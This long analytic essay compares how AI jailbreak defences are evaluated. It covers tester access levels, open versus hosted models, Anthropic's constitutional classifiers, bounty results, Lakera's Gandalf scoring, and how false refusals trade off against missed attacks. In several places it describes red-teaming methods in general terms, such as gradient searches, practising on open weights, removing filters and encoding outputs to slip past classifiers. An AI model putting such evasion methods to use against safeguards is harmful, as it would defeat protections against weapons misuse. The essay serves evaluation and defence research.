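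CAISI (2026) had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro two months earlier, but reported only its capabilities and cost. In the best-known safeguard comparison, from September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US reference models.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says the weights ran locally, which can be true only of the open-weight models. The four US models in the evaluation were two versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. If the 8% is an average of all four, each might have answered 8% of requests, or gpt-oss might have answered 32% and the hosted models none. Comparing DeepSeek with gpt-oss would best isolate the effect of safety training. Even the gap between DeepSeek's 94% and 32% is too large for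 hosting alone to explain, but the average doesn't show how large the gap between the two models was.

### When the attacker cannot remove the defence

Open weights help the attacker less directly in prompt injection. The company running the agent chooses its defences, and the attacker can't switch them off. But the attacker can download the same model and practise on it in private, using gradients and unlimited attempts. A realistic test would let the attacker develop attacks with full access to the model and then deliver them as text to a defended copy.

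CAISI tested a weaker attacker than that. None of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system that searched for attacks tailored to each model needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against the closed US models. This is useful evidence for a company that plans to run GLM-5.2 without an added filter. If the company plans to add one, it would need to test the model with the filter in place, and its agents might then compare better with the US services.

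### One model reached by two routes

The clearest way to measure how much protection a hosted service adds is to test the same model inside and outside it. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) came close to this. It tested the model through Moonshot's own service, with the filter active and reasoning on, and through another company's copy of the official weights, with no filter and reasoning off.

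One test measured how often Kimi K3 tried to persuade people of harmful things when asked. On topics that involved undermining human control, it tried 7% of the time through Moonshot's service and 95% through the other route. On uncontroversially harmful topics, the rates were 0% and 58%.

It would be easy to credit the filter with the whole difference, but the reasoning setting changed at the same time. Agarwal acknowledges this and treats the two routes as a range of results. To separate the two causes, a tester would need all four combinations:

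| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on | Tested | Not tested |
| Filter off | Not tested | Tested |

With the filter off and the reasoning on, a rate near 7% would mean that reasoning accounted for most of the difference, and a rate near 95% would suggest that the filter did. Anyone with enough hardware can run that missing test on an open-weight model, but usually only the developer can arrange it on a hosted one.

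### What testers can see and switch off

Most testers use a public interface, as a customer would, so they test the real service but can't always tell what happened inside it. Agarwal put 1,273 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 26.4%. The service had blocked 757 of the questions, and the model got 65.1% of the others right, so a tester who overlooked the blocking would have underestimated the model's knowledge.

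A tester with an ordinary account can also lose access. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access after two days of traffic from the biology test and another test, partly because he was using an OpenAI model as a judge. He found no sign that the company had blocked individual responses because of this traffic. A log of attempts would therefore have shown no defence, although OpenAI had noticed the traffic and acted on it. Special accounts avoid this interruption, so tests that use them don't measure this safeguard.

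Special accounts vary widely in how much more they reveal. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts testers' access into three levels. The report, from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It covers only closed models, and Google supported the project. The table gives the parts most relevant to testing a defence.

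| What the tester gets | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | Final text and refusals | Token probabilities, full chain of thought | Raw activations and outputs |
| Model internals | Nothing | Some activations, limited details of the architecture | All parameters, architecture and internal states |
| Changes to the model | None | Further training on the tester's data | Any change |
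| Settings | Basic documentation, if any | System prompts and environment settings | Everything, including deployment settings |
| Developer's data | Minimal documentation | Past evaluation results | Training data and threat models |

Companies disagree about which level outsiders should get. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access", including unprotected versions of models where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled what "sufficient" means. Two companies could both follow the code while one offers level 1 and the other level 3, and their outside testers' results would not be comparable.

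The levels also combine what a tester can see with what a tester can change, and these are better kept apart. Hurel and colleagues list changes to safety controls alongside changes to the model's parameters. Yet CAISI accessed Claude and GPT models through a cloud service with their system safeguards disabled. This gave it one kind of control that an ordinary customer lacks, without necessarily letting it see any more of the model's internals. A report should state both what testers could see and what they could change, since "level 1" would be a misleading description of a test with the filters off.

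How testers used any extra information also matters. If the outside testers of GPT-5.6 used the classifier verdicts that OpenAI showed them to improve their attacks, the results apply to an attacker with better feedback than real attackers have. An expert who needed seven hours with that feedback might have needed far longer without it. If the testers looked at the verdicts only afterwards, to see which layer had stopped each attack, the success rate still applies to an ordinary attacker.

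### When developers test each other

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published the results together. As rivals, each had a reason to look hard for faults in the other's models. According to OpenAI, the two companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run. The results therefore apply mainly to the models, and only a little to the products that customers were using.

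Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped more readily with misuse, such as drug synthesis. VentureBeat includes o4-mini among the reasoning models that resisted jailbreaks. Both accounts can be right, because a model may resist a jailbreak and still comply with a harmful request in a simulated scenario.

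An exchange like this is fairer than a company's usual comparisons with its competitors because both companies work from outside. Normally, a developer can attack its own model with gradients and full records of its reasoning, but has to attack a rival's through the public interface. If it publishes both results side by side, the rival's model will tend to look stronger than it is. For an exchange to be even, the companies would also have to relax equivalent safeguards, and "some safeguards" could mean different things at each company.

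Developers' own system cards give more detail about safeguards, but their tests differ. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's computer-use tests both give attack success rates with and without certain safeguards, so readers can see how much those safeguards help. However, OpenAI's figures are for a user who wants help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic's are for a third party who injects instructions, so readers can't use them to tell which company's safeguards help more.

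Neither company can run the other's test without help, because only a service's owner can turn off its blocking. Two developers that wanted comparable cards could agree on one attacker and one set of requests, and each could publish its results with safeguards on and off.

### Do FAR.AI's unequal settings matter?

Timm and colleagues used public interfaces to test the four main models on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Even with public interfaces, a tester has to choose settings, and the same setting may not be available on every interface.

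| Model | Reasoning in the first stage | Reasoning in later stages | Maximum output, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Medium | High | 128,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | High | 128,000 |
| Grok 4.5 | High | High | 30,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | High | 8,192 |

They argue that the difference in reasoning level doesn't affect the ranking. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, since the model has more chance to notice the trick and a monitor has more text to examine. Only the two strongest models ran at the lower level, which should have made them look weaker if it had any effect, and they still ranked highest.

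That argument fails if some attacks succeed only when a model reasons for longer. Such an attack would have failed the first stage at medium reasoning, so the team would not have tried it at high. The results for the previous models offer some reassurance, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ran at their second-highest reasoning levels from the start and the team found no universal jailbreaks for them either.

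A real attacker can choose the reasoning setting and would pick whichever one weakens the defence most. Timm and colleagues call high reasoning a conservative choice because it tests models near their most robust. An attacker who turns the reasoning down would therefore probably find more jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini than they did. They found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but that result doesn't cover settings below medium. Setting every model to "high" would not make the test equal, because companies define their own levels. Testing each service at its least robust available setting would be closer to what an attacker would do.

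The difference in output limits probably matters less than the difference in reasoning levels, even though it looks larger. A limit that cuts off a harmful answer could make a successful attack look like a failure, so Gemini's low limit could only have made it appear stronger. That can't explain why Gemini did worse than Claude and GPT, though it could in principle explain why Gemini did better than Grok. But the limit is very unlikely to have hidden dozens of universal jailbreaks, because Timm and colleagues found possible cut-offs in fewer than 0.1% of cases at the lower limit, and usually only a small part of the answer was missing.

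### Defences that only a developer can build

Suppose a user persuades a model to encode a dangerous answer. A company that sells a text filter receives only the encoded text and has to recognise or decode it, while the model's developer may be able to read the plain-language reasoning that came before it. Timm and colleagues suggest that this reasoning may also be harder to disguise, because users can tell a model what style to answer in, but developers don't have to train its hidden reasoning to follow such instructions.

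Monitors on a model's activations have a similar advantage, since an attacker has to change the computation they measure while still getting a useful answer from it. Timm and colleagues think such monitors can be harder to bypass in many cases, although they need careful calibration. (The probes that Alotaibi and Ahmed broke show that access to activations does not guarantee a strong defence.)

Developers also have better material for testing. They can study how real users get past their safeguards, check a new filter against ordinary traffic before deploying it, and use gradients to search for weaknesses in the whole system. The vendor of a text filter must rely on its own customers' data, public attacks and whatever models it can obtain. If both report a 2% attack success rate, the developer's figure may come from a much harder test, or from an easier one if the developer's other safeguards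 were also blocking attacks.

A comparison can easily miss this kind of inequality. In the equal-budget test, the defence LADE outperformed the guard model WildGuard, but LADE needs the main model's token probabilities, which RUSI's framework places at level 2, whereas WildGuard needs only text. This difference doesn't matter to a company running its own open-weight model, so LADE's full lead applies there, but a vendor protecting somebody else's hosted model may be unable to use LADE at all.

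A buyer who already uses a hosted model wants to know how much a vendor's filter would add to the developer's own safeguards. Testing the filter alone won't show this, because the filter may mostly catch attacks that the developer already blocks. The buyer needs attack success rates for the whole service with and without the filter, measured against an attacker who adapts to each version.

### Two defences that change places

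An invented example shows how much the attacker's access can matter. A developer is choosing between two defences for one model. Defence A is a safety classifier that checks each prompt and answer. Defence B retrains the model so that it loses much of its dangerous knowledge. Attackers of equal skill make the same number of attempts on the same requests at each level of access, and the table gives the attackers' highest success rate.

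| Attacker's access | Defence A (classifier) | Defence B (retraining) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text only | 10% | 25% |
| Output probabilities, and the classifier's score | 35% | 30% |
| Full view of the internals | 80% | 40% |
| Full view, and able to change or remove the defence | 95% | 60% |

When the attacker sees only text, A is the better defence because a refusal gives the attacker almost no useful information, while B's model retains some dangerous knowledge that persistent questioning can extract. When the attacker has a full view of the internals, A becomes much weaker than B because the attacker can use gradients to find wording that the classifier misses. An attacker who runs the system can delete A's classifier, but has to retrain B's model to restore the lost knowledge.

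A developer that plans a hosted service should choose A, and one that plans to publish the weights should choose B. Averaging the four rows would favour B, but the average wouldn't help either developer because no attacker has an average level of access.

The rates in each column should never fall from one row to the next, since an attacker with more access can always ignore the extra access and use the attack from the earlier row. Readers can use this rule to check the quality of a published test, because a fall means the tester searched less well for attacks in the later row.

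Now suppose that one company uses A in a hosted service, while another uses B in a model that anyone can download. Their real attackers succeed 10% and 60% of the time. How much of that 50-point gap is due to the defences? Write r(D, x) for the success rate against defence D with access x, where h is text-only access to a hosted service and w is full control of the weights. Then

r(B, w) − r(A, h) = [r(B, h) − r(A, h)] + [r(B, w) − r(B, h)].

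The first bracket is the difference between the defences at the same access, which accounts for 25 − 10 = 15 points of the gap. The second is the effect of releasing B's weights, which accounts for the other 60 − 25 = 35 points.

That split depends on the level of access at which the two companies are compared. If both are compared under full control, B is better by 35 points, and publishing A's weights would have raised A's rate by 85 points. The total gap is still 50 points. The part of the gap due to the defences therefore has no single value, and a tester has to report the access level used for the comparison.

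### Reporting results by access

A report that compares two defences could start with a table like the one above and add what each defence needs, such as text, output probabilities, activations or the ability to retrain the model. Each cell should give the number of attempts, the settings, and anything the tester could see that a real attacker couldn't. The report should mark cells without a result as "not tested" or "not possible", because readers may mistake an empty cell for a zero.

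The report can then compare the defences twice, once with attackers given the same level of access to both, and once with the access that real attackers would have to each.

The case for common access is that testers compare models under the same conditions, so an improvement to an open-weight model's safety training will show in the results. In a comparison by real access, almost every open-weight model might rank near the bottom, however much work went into it. Common access also suits a company that has already decided how to host its model and only needs to choose a filter. Its main limitation is that outsiders can usually only exchange text with rival closed models, and the ranking at that level of access may not hold at any other.

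Comparing defences under the access attackers really have is the better way to judge risk. A government that wants to know where people could get help with a weapon has no use for a result that assumes they will leave a downloaded model's filters in place. Comparing defences this way also holds a company responsible for deciding to publish the weights or return output probabilities. But the result depends on those decisions as well as the quality of the defence, so it shouldn't be used alone to decide which defence to copy.

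For a closed model, the rows below text-only access are hard for outsiders to fill in because the tests require access at level 2 or 3. Hurel and colleagues warn that each step up increases security risks, including theft of the model. A developer could run those tests itself and let a trusted outsider check them. The results would matter even if the company never intends to release the weights, because a thief who copied the model would move from the first row of the table to the last, where a classifier on the company's servers gives no protection.

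## Comparing defences at an equal rate of false refusals

Even with the same attacker, access and judge, a comparison can mislead if one defence blocks many more harmless requests than the other. A filter that refused everything would stop every attack but be useless, and any vendor can improve its product's score by making the product stricter before a test. An attack success rate therefore needs to be reported with the share of harmless requests that the defence blocked at the same settings.

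### What a threshold does

Let C(t) be the share of harmful requests that a safety classifier scores above its blocking threshold t, and F(t) the share of harmless ones. Lowering t raises both, so the service blocks more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests. Plotting C against F for every t gives the classifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows this trade-off. A published pair of error rates corresponds to a single point on that curve.

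Suppose a service gets one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. At their default thresholds, two classifiers do as follows.

| | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier X | 95 of 100 | 0.5%, or about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Classifier Y | 90 of 100 | 0.05%, or about 500 | 15% |

X catches five more harmful requests and blocks about 4,500 more harmless ones, or 900 for each extra catch. Whether or not that is worthwhile, these results are weak evidence of which classifier is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because X's vendor may have chosen a lower threshold.

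To compare both classifiers at the same false-refusal rate, the tester runs them on the same harmless requests and sorts each one's scores from highest to lowest. For a rate of 0.05%, the tester sets each classifier's threshold just below its 500th highest score. The tester then runs the harmful requests at those thresholds and repeats the procedure for other rates. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, but they include the two points above).

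| False-refusal rate | X catches | Y catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 64 | 81 |
| 0.05% | 82 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 87 | 92 |
| 0.5% | 95 | 94 |
| 1% | 97 | 95 |

In this case Y is clearly better for a service that tolerates 0.05% false refusals, and the two are practically tied at 0.5%. The default figures would also have been consistent with X catching 93 at 0.05%, which would have made X the better classifier at both rates.

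Some papers summarise the curve by the area under it, as Fomin's scores for familiar and held-out datasets did. The area covers every false-refusal rate from 0% to 100%, but a popular service probably has to operate below 0.5%, which is only one two-hundredth of that range. A classifier can therefore have a larger area than another and still perform worse at rates below 0.5%.

Rates this low are also hard to measure. At 0.05%, a sample of 10,000 harmless requests would contain about five false refusals, and estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 200,000 requests. Specialised test sets can't provide that estimate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar but unsafe ones. The set is good for finding crude over-caution, but the lab now marks it as saturated, and 450 prompts could never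 distinguish between rates this low on ordinary traffic.

### Anthropic's classifiers, version by version

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's first published system of this type. A language model generates training examples guided by a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and the developers use these examples to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The abstract reports results from two different systems: one underwent over 3,000 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, and the other increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

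| Version | Attacks | Result | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | People, for about 4,720 hours | No report answered all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model | About 44% |
| Improved version for the same broad domain | A sample of prompts from the prototype's red-teaming | Fewer successes than against the prototype | About 1.7% |
| Improved version for chemical weapons only | Automated attacks of kinds absent from training | Over 95% blocked, compared with 14% for the model alone | 0.38 points above the unguarded model |

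The prototype blocked nearly half of ordinary traffic, which Sharma and colleagues call impractically high. Its success against about 183 active red-teamers is still informative, because a filter that strict could have failed anyway. But it doesn't show how long the 0.38-point version would have lasted, since no red-teamers attacked that version. The replayed prompts don't show this either, because people had written them to beat the prototype. The 0.38-point figure is also uncertain. It comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The third version also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

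A year later, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems using broadly the same test design. Red-teamers in a bounty programme tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A break counted as "high-risk" if the system answered more than five of them in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
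|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one break took 30 hours. The largest and least disputable change is in compute. The final system uses about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, because a probe that adds almost no compute reads all traffic and passes only about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

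The first two rows are the best matched on refusals, because Cunningham and colleagues set both thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On live traffic, the exchange classifier refused about half as many requests as the older design and had fewer breaks per attempt, so extra strictness can't explain its lead. Luck might explain it. If the two designs were equally easy to break, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would happen about a quarter of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 breaks in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. Chance would produce a split at least that favourable to the newer systems about one time in 20.

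But pooling mixes results gathered under different rules. Before testing the cascade, the company replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top bounty to $35,000, and began giving red-teamers sample questions with their marking schemes. The last two systems were both tested under these new rules, but they protected different models, and the final one refused more traffic than the cascade. Its lower break rate could come from a stricter setting, and with one break against five it could easily be chance. The bounty programme also missed universal jailbreaks for the cascade, which experts working outside the programme found with substantial effort and automated tools.

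The comparisons within the paper's table are fairer than its headline comparison, which sets the final system's 0.05% refusal rate against the 0.38% from 2025, a drop of almost 90%. The company's newer build of the older design refused 0.073% of requests, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. These figures count every refusal, so none is strictly a false-refusal rate. If 100 requests in a million were truly harmful, up to a fifth of the final system's 500 refusals per million could have been correct.

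Two defences that falsely refuse equally often on one set of harmless requests may also differ on another. In a separate test on about 7,000 saved red-team exchanges, the probe almost matched a fine-tuned classifier when both refused 0.1% of WildChat, but it flagged more of the harmless scientific requests. An average can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. If chemists sent 1% of a service's traffic and received all of its false refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would be 5% for them.

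### Gandalf and the separation of users from attackers

A sensible score has to treat attackers and ordinary users as separate populations. The share of all requests handled correctly combines them, and can rank a service with no filter above one with a defence. In the example, X handles 99.5% of requests correctly and Y 99.95%, but a service with no filter handles 99.99% correctly, because only 100 of the million requests are harmful.

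Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, build a framework called D-SEC on that separation. They work at the security company Lakera, which runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Winning requires entering the password, so the game needs no judge. D-SEC gives a defence the score

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR,

where Q measures security, R measures usefulness to ordinary users, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on usefulness. Q is usually the share of attackers who never succeed in a whole session, however many attempts they make, and R the share of users who get through a session without a single block.

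Counting by session instead of by single request changes the comparison of X and Y, even with the same classifiers and thresholds. Suppose everyone sends 20 messages and the errors are independent (real ones aren't). X then stops 36% of attackers and leaves 90% of users undisturbed, while Y stops 12% and leaves 99% undisturbed. Y is now the better defence if λ is above about 0.74, whereas λ had to be above 0.92 when counting single requests.

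For their experiment, Pfister and colleagues assigned players at random to one of three language models and one of three tasks, and shuffled the order of three defences: a search for forbidden words, a second model that checks the conversation, and a long defensive system prompt. They collected about 280,000 attacks. For the users' side they took 1,000 general chatbot prompts and wrote 60 harmless ones designed to trip the defences. For most defences, usefulness differed greatly between the two sets, so a developer who picks the easy set can report almost any defence as painless. (With 60 prompts, each false refusal is worth 1.7 points, so the second set gives only a rough figure.)

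A defence can make a model less useful without making it refuse. The long system prompt made the models' answers to harmless requests noticeably shorter and changed their content, even when nothing was blocked. Counting only refusals therefore favours defences inside the model over external filters, which don't change an answer unless they block it.

Layering defences involves the same trade-off. When Pfister and colleagues resubmitted players' final prompts to all three defences, only 14.5% triggered all of them. Blocking a prompt when any defence flags it is therefore much more secure than blocking it only when all three do, but it also accumulates the false refusals of all three. The best rule for combining the defences changed with λ, and for some values it lay between these two.

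The paper warns readers not to rank the types of defence on these results. Its system prompt received more work than its checking model, and the paper says that making different defences equally restrictive is hard. A system prompt has no threshold to adjust, as filters do, so it can only be made more or less restrictive by rewording it.

### What a single score can hide

For its safety index, Artificial Analysis tests each model on harmful requests and on harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. The score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on the harmful requests and the compliance rate on the harmless ones. The refusal rate has the larger weight because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. The compliance rate is included so that a model can't rank first by refusing everything.

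An arithmetic mean is still generous to a model that refuses everything. If refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones, that model would score 67 out of 100, beating the 65 scored by a model that refused 60% of harmful requests and answered 75% of harmless ones. HiveTrace, which runs a leaderboard of guard models, uses the harmonic mean instead. For a catch rate c and a compliance rate u, this is 2cu / (c + u), so a filter that blocks everything scores zero.

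The table gives X's and Y's scores under several rules. The fourth row uses borderline requests instead of ordinary traffic, with invented refusal rates of 20% for X and 5% for Y.

| Scoring rule | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, default thresholds | 97.3 | 95.0 |
| Refusals count double, default thresholds | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Harmonic mean, default thresholds | 97.2 | 94.7 |
| Refusals count double, borderline requests | 90.0 | 91.7 |
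| Refusals count double, both at 0.05% false refusals | 88.0 | 93.3 |

A combined score can hide a reversal in ranking. When both classifiers refuse the same share of harmless traffic, Y is ahead of X by more than five points. The first three rules all rank X higher because its threshold is lower, so their agreement does not show that X is the better defence.

They did so because they compare percentages of groups of very different sizes. One harmful request is 1% of the harmful requests, while 1% of the harmless ones is about 10,000 requests. Under an equal-weight mean, one extra catch can therefore offset up to 10,000 false refusals, and doubling the weight on refusing harmful requests raises that to 20,000. X adds only 900 for one extra catch, so it easily scores higher. Borderline requests make the score more sensitive to over-blocking, which is a good reason for Artificial Analysis to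 use harmless requests close to the harmful ones. But the order in the fourth row then depends on the weight. Y leads until refusing harmful requests counts three times as much as complying with harmless ones, where the two tie, and X leads above that.

### How much a missed attack should count

The right weight depends on the harm. X is worth its extra false refusals if the average harmful request that it catches and Y misses would have done more damage than 900 false refusals. Suppose each false refusal costs a user $1 in lost time. For requests to write scam emails, $900 is probably more than the harm prevented, so Y is the better choice. For requests about a pathogen, suppose one answer has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to 1,000 deaths. At $10 million per death, the expected harm is $10,000, which is far more than $900, so X is the better choice.

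That is the main argument for accepting more false refusals where misuse could be catastrophic, and it is a strong one. Anthropic applied similar reasoning in setting an unusually wide safety margin around Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. For the same reason, a single weight probably can't suit an index that covers several kinds of harm.

People who want a less strict filter can reply that a false refusal costs more than $1. In a dangerous field, false refusals disproportionately affect people doing vaccine research or fixing vulnerable software, and blocking them can cause the kind of harm the filter is meant to prevent. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic. A block also prevents less harm than the calculation assumes if the attacker can rephrase the request or use another company's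 model. The one-in-a-million figure is also a guess. Raising it tenfold would justify 100,000 false refusals per catch, and assuming a large enough catastrophe would justify almost any level of strictness.

Pfister and colleagues leave the weight λ to the developer. They count every successful attack as equally severe, though they suggest that others could weight attacks by severity and likelihood. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false refusals instead of choosing a weight. They searched for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while adding no more than 0.5 points of false refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations. The limits were looser for single-turn conversations (5%) and for a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful (5 points). A limit still reflects a judgement about how many false refusals users should tolerate, but readers can see and dispute it more easily than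 a weight inside an average.

### Publishing the curve

Developers and buyers won't agree on how to weigh false refusals against missed attacks, so it is better to publish the trade-off curve beside any score. A buyer who can tolerate 0.1% false refusals can then find the catch rate at that point, and one guarding against a worse harm can check it at a higher rate of false refusals. Five points between 0.01% and 1% would be enough for most purposes, with separate curves for general traffic and for professions whose work is closest to the dangerous subject. The report should specify which harmless requests were used, how many there were, and how much computation the defence uses, since a better curve may come from a classifier that requires too much computation to run on every message.

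With saved attacks, drawing the curve takes almost no extra work, because the tester can keep the scores from one run and apply every threshold afterwards. Adaptive attacks take more work, because an attacker who faces a strict threshold keeps searching until an attack scores below it. Results at one threshold therefore don't show how the same attacker would have done at another. The tester has to repeat the attack at each threshold, and may have the budget for only two or three.

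Outsiders usually can't change a hosted service's threshold, so they can measure each service at only one setting. If one service has both fewer successful attacks and fewer false refusals than another, it ranks higher at those settings however the two are weighted. If one is better on attacks and the other on false refusals, comparing them requires results at other thresholds. Only the developers can provide these, by running the same test at several thresholds or letting a trusted tester do it.
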